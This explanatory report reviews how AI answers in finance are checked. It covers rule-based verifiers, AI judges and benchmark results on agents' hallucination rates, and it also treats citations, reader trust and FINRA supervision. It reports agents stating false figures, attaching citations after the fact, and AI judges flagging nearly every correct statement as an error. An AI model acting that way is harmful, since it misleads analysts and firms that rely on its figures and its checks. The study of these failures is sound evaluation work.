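VeriFin's record of no false accepts is impressive, but the tests suited the system. Hall and colleagues built the XBRLFiling questions from the calculations that companies declare in their filings, which is also where VeriFin looks for formulas. Of the 59 metrics in VeriFin's standard list, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. Some samples are also tiny. VeriFin accepted only ten of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on FinanceBench. All ten were right, but with so few answers, the true share of accepted answers that are right could plausibly be as low as 69%.

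### Can another AI model do the checking?

An AI judge is easier to set up than VeriFin because nobody has to write rules or match figures to tags. It can also assess claims that no rule covers. But AI judges make many mistakes, and they are too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others.

Guan and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge in five tests. On XBRLFiling, Haiku rejected 247 of 501 right answers, although it had written them itself. It also rejected about half of the right answers on FinanceBench and well over half on FinQA and TAT-QA, a similar collection of questions about text and tables. On longer answers from financial agents, however, it accepted 120 of 190 wrong answers and rejected only 12 right ones. The judge could read the full record of each agent's work, which may have made wrong answers look well supported.

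When asked to look for errors, some models can be so strict that they flag nearly every correct statement. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) gave models the main financial statements of 43 large US companies and asked whether the numbers were consistent. Some versions were clean, and others had one number changed, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Nine of the 14 models flagged at least 41 of the 43 clean versions as wrong, and seven of those nine, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, flagged all 43.

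The models' arithmetic was usually right. GPT-4.1, for example, added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of assets that the simplified statement didn't list. The instructions included a checklist of simplified totals, which probably encouraged such mistakes. The models might raise fewer false alarms with better instructions.

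Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 changed versions and raised no false alarms, but many of the changed numbers were unintentionally easier to spot because they had decimals, such as $534.66 million in a statement that otherwise used whole millions. After Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4 caught 79%, still with no false alarms. The newer Sonnet 4.6 flagged every clean statement, so a firm can't assume that a newer model will check figures more accurately.

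Fixed rules had trouble with missing lines too. A program that checked 15 accounting relationships raised no false alarms but missed 47% of the errors. When Panda increased the number of relationships to 30, the program caught every error but also flagged every clean statement, because some of the new rules needed figures that the statements didn't include. When a total depends on a missing line, a checker that can abstain can decline to judge it, which is better than flagging an error.

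### Five checks instead of one

A figure can pass one check and fail another, so Guan and colleagues designed FinVerify to apply up to five.

| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Temporal integrity | Whether the cited documents were public by the date the question specifies |
| Source fidelity | Whether the inputs are in the evidence and agree with any filed XBRL facts |
| Comparability | Whether the inputs have compatible periods, units and entities, and the answer has the requested unit |
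| Accounting integrity | Whether the calculation gives the reported figure and agrees with the company's declared totals |
| Financial-model fidelity | Whether the formula fits the question |

A language model first extracts each input with its period, its unit and a word-for-word quote. Software then discards any quote that isn't in the evidence or doesn't contain the number. This stops the model from inventing support, but the model can still attach the wrong period to a genuine number.

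Fixed rules then determine which checks apply. FinVerify rejects the answer if any check proves an error, accepts it if they all pass, and otherwise abstains. Every check has to pass because a wrong answer may fail only one. The answer that left inventory out of Texas Instruments' current assets passed every applicable check except the one against the company's calculation linkbase, which has five items in that total, while the answer had four.

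On XBRLFiling, FinVerify recalculated the totals directly, without the Z3 solver. It checked the same 600 Claude Haiku 4.5 answers as VeriFin and accepted 484 right answers and one wrong one, while VeriFin accepted 455 right answers and no wrong ones. The similar results suggest that the tagged facts and declared totals matter more than the solver.

### Why the results get worse without tagged data

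The table gives FinVerify's results on all five tests. The third column shows the percentage of answers that were right before any checking. The next two show precision, the percentage of accepted answers that were right.

| Test | Evidence available to FinVerify | Right before checking | FinVerify's precision | AI judge's precision | Wrong answers FinVerify accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | Excerpt, tagged facts and declared totals | 83.9% | 99.8% | 98.4% | 1 of 96 |
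| FinanceBench-67 | Passages and the SEC filing | 67.2% | 87.9% | 69.7% | 4 of 22 |
| Agent answers | The agent's record and 10-K tables | 46.8% | 76.7% | 56.4% | 21 of 190 |
| FinQA | Text and a table | 83.9% | 89.0% | 85.2% | 49 of 93 |
| TAT-QA | Text and a table | 90.9% | 92.1% | 93.1% | 43 of 54 |

FinVerify can work out the correct figure without relying on the answer it is checking when it has tagged facts and declared totals. When it has only text and a table, it can check that the inputs are in the evidence and that the calculation gives the reported result, but an answer that uses the wrong row can pass both. FinVerify accepted about 80% of the wrong answers on TAT-QA, compared with about 1% on XBRLFiling.

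This is hard to see from TAT-QA's precision of 92.1% because most of the answers were right to begin with. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. If 90 of 100 answers are right, it accepts 91, and its precision is 99%. If only 50 are right, the same checker accepts 55, and its precision is 91%.

The same effect helps explain the low precision on agent answers, more than half of which were wrong before checking. FinVerify accepted a smaller share of the wrong agent answers than of the wrong FinanceBench answers, but it also accepted only 69 of the 167 correct agent answers. Agent answers have several parts, and language models have to work out what each part claims and match it to the right table, so there are more chances for error.

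FinVerify accepted four answers on FinanceBench that were counted as wrong, but at least one may be correct. One of the answers was 20.0, and the reference answer was "approximately $20 billion". The AI judge also accepted all four.

The test also gave FinVerify an advantage over the judge, which had a single fixed set of instructions and couldn't read the tagged facts or the full filings. Guan and colleagues designed the five checks after studying the same 190 wrong agent answers they used in the test, so FinVerify may do worse on new ones.

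### What a cautious checker costs

Guo and colleagues report that FinGround costs $0.003 per question to run and finishes 95% of questions within 3.8 seconds. Using GPT-4o for the checks would cost $0.047 per question, so they trained a small model to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. The VeriFin and FinVerify papers give no prices, but FinVerify usually calls a language model only once per answer, or several times for an agent's answer.

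Staff time is likely to cost far more. FinGround normally rewrites a claim it can't verify, while VeriFin and FinVerify leave someone to deal with every answer they don't accept. The table shows how many answers that would be. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote all of these answers except the agent ones, which came from five models.

| Checker and test | Coverage (share not abstained on) | Right answers rejected | Answers left for a person |
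|---|---|---|---|
| VeriFin, XBRLFiling | 98.8% | 46 | 145 of 600 (24%) |
| FinVerify, XBRLFiling | 99.3% | 17 | 115 of 600 (19%) |
| VeriFin, FinanceBench | 80.6% | 9 | 39 of 67 (58%) |
| FinVerify, FinanceBench | 74.6% | 6 | 34 of 67 (51%) |
| FinVerify, agent answers | 81.2% | 65 | 267 of 357 (75%) |

People still have to review the answers that FinVerify rejects, so high coverage doesn't necessarily save much work. If an analyst takes five minutes per answer, checking all 357 agent answers would take about 30 hours, and checking only the ones that FinVerify didn't accept would take about 22. The firm would save 7.5 hours, but 21 of the 90 answers that FinVerify accepted would be wrong, and nobody would have checked them. FinVerify might speed up the review by giving reasons for its rejections, but it isn't accurate enough to approve agent answers by itself. Guan and colleagues intend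 it as an aid to human reviewers.

On XBRLFiling, the analyst would check only 115 answers instead of 600 and would miss one error. Automatic approval is therefore much easier to justify for totals from tagged financial statements.

### What these systems can't check

Many figures in company disclosures have no machine-readable tags. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* page lists what US companies must tag in their annual and quarterly reports, including the cover page, the financial statements and the footnotes. The list doesn't include management's discussion of the results, where Apple gives its gross margin percentage. Software can still search the text for such a figure or, in some cases, recalculate it from tagged inputs.

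Some other disclosures are machine-readable but need their own rules. Zhu and colleagues had to set out 216 rules for deriving the right answers about investment managers' holdings, executives' deferred pay and ordinary financial statements. Of these, 22 came from an outside authority such as the SEC's instructions. The other 194 were the researchers' own choices, and different choices could have changed some of the answers.

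Private companies generally don't file 10-Ks, so there are usually no tagged facts to check an answer against. A checker could compare the answer with accounts the company supplied, but it would have to work from text and tables, as in the FinQA and TAT-QA datasets.

None of the three systems can verify forecasts or judgments. If an answer includes a forecast that Harrow Tools will have revenue of $550 million next year, software can confirm that Harrow's management gave that forecast, but not that it will come true. Software also can't settle a judgment, such as whether Harrow's debt is high. Hall and colleagues' tests excluded questions that needed only qualitative interpretation.

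Filings can also contain errors. Software can find some of them by checking whether the numbers in a filing are consistent. If a company reports total assets of $100 million but current assets of $60 million and noncurrent assets of $45 million, at least one figure must be wrong.

Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *AUDITFLOW*, collected 1,000 such inconsistencies from 548 filings by 319 companies. Fixed checks alone identified both the reported value and the correct one in 86.7% of cases. Adding a team of AI agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised this to 87.7%, while agents based on three of the other five models did worse than the checks alone. On a smaller sample, removing the fixed checks from agents based on GPT-6.1-sol reduced accuracy from 83.3% to 23.3%. Every case contained a known error, so the results don't show how often the system would flag a correct filing.

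Consistency checks can't find an error that runs through the whole filing. When Harrow booked sales too early, its revenue, profit and receivables could all have been too high by matching amounts. Every total would have added up, and a checker that relied on the original 10-K would have accepted revenue of $500 million. FinGround uses the most recent filing when it finds conflicting figures, so it could catch the error only after Harrow restated its revenue as $460 million.

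## How often do current financial agents state false facts?

Current financial agents get few individual facts wrong, but they write long responses, so many responses contain at least one false fact. In a November 2026 test of 18 agents, hallucinations made up 0.03% to 2.38% of an agent's claims, depending on the agent, and appeared in 0.9% to 47.0% of its responses.

### A two-stage audit

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, gave all 18 agents the same 230 financial requests, taken from real usage logs. One person asked whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds, and another wanted a full valuation of a Chinese food company. Each agent combines a language model with software that runs the model and determines what tools and information it receives.

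Most of the requests have no single right answer, so the researchers checked individual facts. A language model split the responses into about 233,000 atomic claims, leaving out forecasts, opinions and recommendations. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then audited each claim in two stages:

1. Does the agent's record support the claim? The record includes retrieved text, tool outputs and calculations whose inputs appear there. The agent's own reasoning doesn't count.
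2. Does the evidence confirm or refute the claim? The auditor can reuse reliable material from the record, and looks for more when that material is insufficient or conflicting.

The two verdicts give four outcomes.

| Does the record support it? | Verdict on the facts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Confirmed, refuted or unresolved | Grounded |
| No | Confirmed | True but ungrounded |
| No | Unresolved | Unverified |
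| No | Refuted | Hallucinated |

"Hallucination" is therefore narrower here than "false claim", because a grounded claim can still be false. For example, when asked what chapter 2 of the investing book *The Intelligent Investor* says, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash replied that inflation averaged about 3% a year from 1915 to 1970, which matched some reading notes it had found online. The book gives about 2.5% and uses 3% as an assumption about the future. The auditor refuted the claim but still classed it as grounded, because the error came from the notes.

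This distinction helps a developer decide whether to fix the model or its sources, but a reader is misled either way. Across the 18 agents, the auditor refuted 231 grounded claims, and the published rates imply roughly 1,270 hallucinations. Gemini 4 Argon made 38 false grounded claims and about 45 hallucinations, so counting both would nearly double its rate. The figure of 231 is probably too low, because the auditor may have confirmed some false claims using the same faulty source as the agent.

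### How a low claim rate becomes a high response rate

The table gives results for nine of the 18 agents.

| Model and software | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses with a hallucination | True but ungrounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 32.1 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 14.78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 46.2 | 0.09% | 3.0% | 17.20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 55.7 | 0.20% | 10.9% | 12.18% |
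| Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini CLI | 85.1 | 0.23% | 12.6% | 13.38% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex | 70.3 | 0.26% | 13.0% | 5.33% |
| Kimi K3, Kimi | 72.9 | 0.45% | 22.2% | 13.65% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 126.8 | 0.62% | 41.7% | 1.48% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 38.7 | 2.38% | 41.7% | 62.03% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49.0 | 2.13% | 47.0% | 70.91% |

The arithmetic is the same as for unsupported statements in medical answers. If each claim has an independent chance *p* of being a hallucination, a response with *n* claims contains at least one with probability

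1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *p* is 0.5%, the chance of at least one false claim is 5% for a response with 10 claims, 22% for one with 50, and 47% for one with 127.

For DeepSeek on Pi, the formula gives about 55%, but the actual rate was 41.7%. Its false claims clustered, with about 180 of them in 96 responses. A model that misreads one figure may then use it in several sentences.

DuMate's claims were almost four times as likely to be hallucinations as those of DeepSeek on Pi, but the two had the same response rate because DuMate's responses were less than a third as long. Agents can also rank in opposite orders on the two measures. DeepSeek had a higher claim rate on another program, WorkBuddy (0.92%), than on Pi, but a lower response rate (27.4%).

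In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in longer documents. Four agents wrote 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters, and the researchers checked 77,272 of the memos' claims against official sources. Depending on the agent, the sources contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, but 36.94% to 41.11% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim. The memos averaged 54 claims each, so if the errors had been independent, about 47% to 62% of the memos would have contained one. The lower observed share shows that these errors clustered too.

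Luo and colleagues counted any claim that the official sources contradicted, even if the agent had copied it from somewhere else. That broader definition may partly explain why their claim rates are higher than most of those in the table.

The share of responses with hallucinations also treats every error alike, whether it is a wrong date in an aside or a reversed conclusion. Zhou and colleagues therefore scored each response out of 100 against criteria written for the request, then deducted points for false claims according to their severity. DeepSeek on Pi ranked first before the deductions. It lost an average of 7.58 points and fell to fourth, but its final score of 87.84 was still slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 87.27. These scores do not show that DeepSeek on Pi had hallucinations in 96 of its 230 responses and GPT-6 Astra in only two.

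### True claims that the agent never looked up

GPT-6 Astra almost never stated a false fact, but about one in seven of its claims was true but absent from its record. For example, in a response about the property company Charter Hall, it correctly explained that the cost of capital includes both the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand, though nothing it had retrieved defined the term.

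Few readers would want a source for such a basic definition. Claims like this were most common on easy requests, many of which ask for explanations a model can give from memory. Across the 18 agents, such claims averaged about 36% of all claims at the two easiest levels and 13% to 16% at the two hardest.

By contrast, DeepSeek on Pi had 96.5% of its claims supported by its record, compared with 83.8% for GPT-6 Astra, but its claim-level hallucination rate was about 20 times as high. The difference comes from the unsupported claims. Of those that the auditor could settle, 29.5% of DeepSeek's were false, compared with 0.2% of GPT-6 Astra's. The share of claims with a source is therefore a poor guide to how many are false.

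If a firm told its agent to delete every claim that the agent's record doesn't support, 91% of the deleted claims would be true for GPT-6 Astra and 43% for DeepSeek on Pi. Adding a citation to such a claim afterwards would be post-rationalization, because the agent had retrieved nothing that supported it.

The very high ungrounded rates for DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro may be partly due to missing records. The researchers had only partial records for these two agents, and Seed's supported less than 1% of its claims. The agents may have found sources that the auditor couldn't see, so some of the hallucinations counted against them could be errors copied from a source. For the other agents, such errors would have counted as grounded. Without DuMate and Seed, the highest ungrounded rates are 0.92% of claims and 41.7% of responses.

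### A false figure despite correct data

An agent can also retrieve the right data and then contradict it. When asked to analyse Pop Mart, a Chinese toy company listed in Hong Kong, Kimi K3 retrieved a JPMorgan report from August 2026 that gave a share price of HK$153.70, down 18% since the start of the year. It also retrieved a closing price of HK$155.10 for 21 September.

A price of HK$153.70 after an 18% fall implies a starting price of about HK$187 (153.70 ÷ 0.82). At HK$155.10, the shares were therefore down about 17% for the year, but Kimi K3 wrote that they were up 16.6%.

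The size of the change is nearly right, so the model may have dropped a minus sign. The auditor classified the claim as a hallucination because nothing in the record supported a rise and the evidence showed a fall. Better search wouldn't have prevented this error, and a check that only looked for relevant sources in the record would have missed it.

### How reliable are the rates?

Senior financial experts labelled samples of the claims without knowing which model had written them. The auditor's labels matched the experts' final labels on 92.3% of claims in the first stage and 91.6% in the second. The experts agreed with each other about as often, on 93.1% and 90.3% of claims.

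That is good agreement, but the rates are so small that a few missed errors could change them a lot. GPT-6 Astra made about 1,200 claims that its record didn't support, and the auditor refuted two of them. If the auditor missed ten other false claims, the true count would be six times as high. False refutations are less likely, because the researchers rechecked every refuted claim before counting it. The gap between 0.9% and 41.7% of responses is far too large for a few such mistakes to explain, but they could explain small differences between agents.

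NashNova Research built the test, chose the requests, defined the outcomes and ran the audit. It has released the responses, records and verdicts, so other researchers can check its work. Of the 230 requests, 189 were in Chinese, so the results may not carry over to English questions about US filings. The requests are also not a random sample of what people ask, because the researchers removed unclear ones and those that asked for guaranteed returns or specific trade prices.

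### Do better models remove the problem?

Better models make far fewer false claims, but they still make some. The clearest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran three models on the same three programs. The table gives the percentage of responses with a hallucination.

| Model | Codex | Pi | DSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.0 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 21.7 |
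| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 13.0 | 41.7 | 31.3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate on every program, so the choice of model clearly matters, but the program matters too. Switching from Codex to Pi slightly lowered the rates for GPT and Claude but more than tripled DeepSeek's. The programs gave the models different instructions and tools, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible. A firm that changes either the model or the program needs to test the new combination.

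A model can also avoid false claims without being especially capable. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, hallucinated in only 1.7% of its responses but ranked 15th of 18 for quality. It made the fewest claims per response, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong, although its hallucination rate per claim was also low.

Averaged over the 18 agents, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 12.2% on the simplest requests to 19.6% on the hardest. The 12.2% figure is uncertain because the simplest level has only ten requests, but 16 of the 18 agents had higher rates on the two harder levels combined than on the two easier ones.

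Other tests show rapid progress but still many errors. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) tests agents on the work of a junior analyst and gives no credit to an answer that misses an essential fact or figure. In June 2026, the best score was 57.86%, and even the strongest models got about 46% of answers completely right. On version 2.1 of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.47%, Gemini 4 Neon 68.56% and GPT-6.1 Terra 55.96%, according to Vals AI's *Independent Evaluation, Unbiased Benchmarks*. The change of version may account for part of the improvement.

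Agents can lose points on this test for leaving things out, not just for stating false facts. The answer key can also be debatable. One question was whether the insurer Centene had to pay customers a rebate in 2020 or 2025. The agent answered that Centene owed rebates for some local plans but not for the company as a whole, and cited a news report about rebates in Missouri. It failed two checks because, according to the key, Centene owed no rebate in either year.

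Models also still depend on being told which formula to use. In *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (July 2026), Tong, Zhang and colleagues gave models full-length financial statements and asked them to fill in tables averaging about eight figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 70% of the tables right when the question included the formulas and 38% when it didn't. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 66% to 39%.

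Some of these formulas combine figures from several reports. Revenue for the latest twelve months, for example, is this year's revenue so far, plus last year's total, minus last year's revenue for the same months. If Harrow Tools had revenue of $260 million in the first half of this year, $500 million last year and $240 million in the first half of last year, the answer is $520 million. A model that hasn't learned this formula might give the $500 million from the last annual report.

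A single wrong figure fails the whole table, so these scores are lower than they would be if each figure were scored separately. When the models had to give only one figure, removing the formula lowered Gemini's accuracy from 80% to 65%. Newer versions of both models now exist and may get more of the formulas right.

It is also unclear whether better models can be relied on to catch errors in financial statements. In Panda's tests for *FinVerBench*, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than Sonnet 4 because it flagged every statement. It was still 59% accurate because 62 of the 105 statements contained a planted error, but it would have been only 1% accurate if one statement in a hundred had contained an error.

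A calculator would not have prevented most of the false alarms. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the gap it reported was real but had an innocent explanation, such as lines missing from the simplified statement. Panda wrote instructions warning that lines may be missing, but didn't test them across the models.

Models check claims very accurately when they are given the right passage. Vals AI gave systems a claim and an excerpt from a 10-K, and asked whether the excerpt supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it. Language models got between 99.2% and 100% of the 1,960 claims right, including ones where the test's software had changed a single word, such as "less established" to "more established". This task is much easier than FinVerBench because the model doesn't have to work out what is missing from the document.

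## Do citations help readers catch errors, and who must check?

Citations help readers catch errors only if readers check the sources, and most don't. In one trial, people trusted answers slightly more when the answers had citations, but they checked the citations for only about one answer in ten. If another AI model does the checking, a citation can make it misjudge a claim it would otherwise get right. US brokerage firms remain responsible for supervising their AI tools, whether or not the tools cite sources.

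### An error that one click would reveal

The usual argument for citations is that "readers can easily verify" a model's statements, as Aly, Tang and colleagues write in *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024). In one of their examples, Llama 2 was asked who has scored the most goals in world football. It named Lionel Messi, gave a total of 1,281 goals and cited a passage. The passage credits those goals to Pelé, so a reader who checked it could catch the error.

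Anyone who read the passage would notice the mistake, but other readers would see a precise number with a source beside it. The same is true of many financial errors, such as when an agent gave one firm's 256 shares in Take-Two as the holding of the firm's whole group. The number is genuine and the document is on the right subject, so nothing looks wrong until someone compares the answer with the document.

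### Do citations make people trust an answer more?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online in March 2024 for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. A website showed each answer, cut to at most three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

The average rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Having any citation added about 0.4 points, roughly a sixth of the standard deviation. Going from one citation to five made no significant difference.

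The citations increased trust without making the answers more accurate. ChatGPT wrote every answer without citations, and the website then searched Google for the text and attached the top results.

For some participants, the website replaced the search results with random ones from other people's questions. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the increase was small enough to be chance. In their statistical model, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points.

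The gap in trust between answers with relevant citations and answers with random ones is puzzling, given the website's design. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address, which they did for about 10% of the cited answers. For the rest, random citations looked the same as relevant ones, so it's hard to see how they could have lowered anyone's trust by being irrelevant.

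Chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones may explain much of the gap. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are. The simplest reading of the trial is that a bracketed number raised trust a little, whether the citation was relevant or random.

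When participants did look at a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 on average, about the same as an answer with no citation. But finding an irrelevant source didn't make them trust the chatbot's later answers any less.

### Do people prefer answers with more citations?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, measured preference instead of trust. On a public website, people put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and voted for the better answer. The researchers collected 12,652 votes between March and May 2025, then estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning.

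In their model, each unit by which one answer exceeds another on a feature adds a coefficient β to the log-odds that it wins. They normalised the features so that the coefficients are comparable. For the number of citations, β was 0.209. An answer that leads by one normalised unit in citations, and is otherwise evenly matched, therefore has a 55% chance of winning, since 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−0.209</sup>) = 0.55.

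For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. Users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as answers with supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. An answer that covers more material usually has more citations of every kind, and users may be voting for the coverage. "Irrelevant" also includes citations where the page is on a closely related subject or the claim goes slightly beyond its source. Voters would have noticed these only by reading the page carefully.

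In finance, citations that are nearly right are more worrying than obviously wrong ones. A link to a football website in an answer about Harrow Tools would look wrong to anyone who saw it, but a link to Harrow's own 10-K would look right even if the figure came from the wrong column.

### How often do people look?

In the trial by Ding and colleagues, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or 9.8%. "Checked" means only that they moved the mouse over the citation number and saw the source's address, so they can have read the sources for at most those 193 answers. Among people who saw one citation per answer, 25% checked at least once, compared with 58% of those who saw five. Extra citations may encourage some checking, but people are also more likely to move the mouse over one of five numbers by accident.

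*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports similarly low rates for several chatbots. ChatGPT users engaged the most, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Users were mostly satisfied with the answers, even on systems such as Qwen whose references were less accurate.

A financial analyst whose name goes on a report has much more reason to check the sources, so these rates probably understate how often professionals do so. But professionals also face longer answers. In the audit of financial agents by Zhou and colleagues, responses averaged 32 factual claims for GPT-6 Astra and 127 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi software. At one minute per claim, a full review would take about half an hour for the first and more than two hours for the second.

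Few people would spend two hours checking an answer that took minutes to produce. If they checked one claim in ten at random, they would miss any particular false claim 90% of the time. It makes more sense to check the figures that would change the decision if they were wrong first, and background facts last.

### Do models defer to citations too?

A firm could have a second model review the first one's work. This avoids the problem of readers who don't open the cited sources, but a citation can also affect how a model judges a claim.

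Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim came with a real citation, a made-up one or none. The citations gave only an author, a publication and a year, so the models had no source text to read. Another model, Qwen3-8B, classified each response as a hallucination or not. On 1,500 responses, its labels agreed well with human reviewers' labels.

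The table gives the error rates of four models on true claims. The last column describes how a made-up citation affected their errors on false claims.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, made-up citation | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | Fewer |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | No clear change |

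In all seven models, a made-up citation raised the error rate on true claims by 3 to 22 percentage points. Khurana and colleagues attribute this to models deferring to the apparent authority of a source. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because a model that deferred to the citation would accept the true claim and be correct.

Suspicion explains the results better than deference for at least three of the models. When a made-up citation was attached, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B rejected more true claims but made fewer errors on false ones, so they seem to have become warier of any claim with such a citation. Only the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on false claims, by up to 4.6 points, as they would if they deferred to the citation.

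The grading may also account for some of the errors. The grader, Qwen3-8B, received information about the source as well as the correct answer, so it may have marked down responses that accepted a true claim but treated the made-up source as real.

Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. But the researchers had no matching papers for general knowledge and used citations from the other three fields, so a fact about a film could be paired with a medical paper, which is a good reason for suspicion.

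A made-up article in a leading journal had about the same effect as one in an obscure journal. The citation's position made more difference than the journal's prestige. Opening with "According to" and the source was the worst or second-worst format for five of the models, and giving only a name and year was the least harmful for six.

The test didn't include financial claims or the largest commercial models, and legal claims were the least affected. It also differs from a good financial check, in which the reviewing model can read the evidence. In Vals AI's test, models made almost no mistakes when given the right excerpt. A firm that uses a model as a reviewer should probably give it the relevant passage and leave out any assurance that the source is reliable.

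### What a reviewer needs to see

The errors that financial agents make suggest what a citation should contain to help a reviewer. The table uses Apple's operating margin of 31.97% in fiscal 2025 as an example.

| Part of the citation | Apple's operating margin | Mistake it would help expose |
|---|---|---|
| Document and filing date | 2025 10-K, page 29 | Using a report that the company later corrected |
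| Table cells, with row labels | Operating income 133,050; revenue 416,161 | Using gross profit or net income |
| Period | Fiscal 2025 for both cells | Taking one number from the 2024 column |
| Unit | Millions of dollars | Reading millions as thousands |
| Scope | The whole company | Using the services business alone |
| Formula | Operating income ÷ revenue | Dividing by the wrong total |
| Source of the formula | A standard definition, not the 10-K | Overlooking a company's own definition |

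Software can redo the division, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the inputs and formula are right. Showing the cells inside the original table also helps, because a reviewer who sees the 2024 column next to the 2025 one is more likely to notice a mix-up than one who sees an isolated number.

How a system presents evidence affects whether people use it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people judging whether a claim was true engaged more with evidence built into the page, for example in drop-down boxes. The paper also notes that the best design for helping people assess factual accuracy is still unclear.

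### Can detailed evidence make reviewers careless?

More evidence can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of helping people judge AI answers about a document. Participants had the PDF alone, the PDF with an explanation written by a language model, or the PDF with a tool called TopK, presumably a list of the passages that a search ranked highest.

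Participants who had the explanation accepted the AI's answers more often than those with only the PDF, and they seem to have caught fewer errors. They also placed more trust in the AI that had written the answers, although they didn't rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the PDF or the passages. The researchers suggest that this trust could reinforce itself, because people who trust a system more may examine its next answer less critically.

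TopK had the opposite effect, with people accepting fewer answers than they did with the PDF alone. This is an improvement only if the rejected answers were wrong. Still, the contrast suggests that the amount of evidence is less of a danger than having a model generate a justification for its own answer. A reviewer is probably better off with the table row than with a paragraph explaining why the row supports the figure.

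Even a precise citation can draw attention away from an error. The Texas Instruments total, for example, left out inventory. If a citation had highlighted the four genuine figures in that total, a reviewer could have checked each one and approved it. Only someone who looked at the rest of the table could have seen that a line was missing.

A firm can have reviewers look up the most important figures themselves before they see the agent's answer. This takes longer, so it only makes sense for a few figures per document. The firm can also plant some wrong figures in drafts and count how many its reviewers catch. Without a test like this, it can't tell from the number of approved answers how carefully its staff checked them.

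### What US brokerage firms have to do

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms. According to its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), the most common use of generative AI at these firms is summarising documents and extracting information from them, tasks in which citations tend to appear.

FINRA's existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. FINRA also expects firms to have written procedures for supervising work they outsource, so a firm can't pass its duty to supervise to a vendor by buying a product that promises reliable citations.

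The report doesn't create any new requirements, but it lists practices that firms may want to consider:

- keeping logs of the prompts and the model's outputs
- recording which version of the model they used and when
- having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias

None of this requires someone to check every figure, but FINRA's guidance on generative AI does not suggest that a citation can replace a review. A firm has to decide how much checking is reasonable for each use, and the test results can help. Checking only a sample would be easier to defend for totals that software has matched to tagged filings than for answers from financial agents, which FinVerify checked much less reliably.

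FINRA defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. A claim can meet that definition even if it has a source, so a firm that tracks only the share of claims with a supporting source is not measuring the risk that FINRA describes.

AI agents make supervision harder. FINRA warns that their many steps can make a result hard to trace, and that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge for specialised work. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a separate FINRA post, adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced analyst might sense that a segment's share of revenue looks too high and ask which total it was divided by, but an agent may not, and its citation won't prompt the question.

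FINRA published its next annual report on December 7, 2026. A quarter of its member firms have told it they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The regulator warns that AI agents can compound hallucinated errors, for example when a later step builds on a false figure from an earlier one. It suggests keeping detailed logs of what agents do, making clear who can shut them down, and giving them no access to systems for trading, payments or changing customer accounts.

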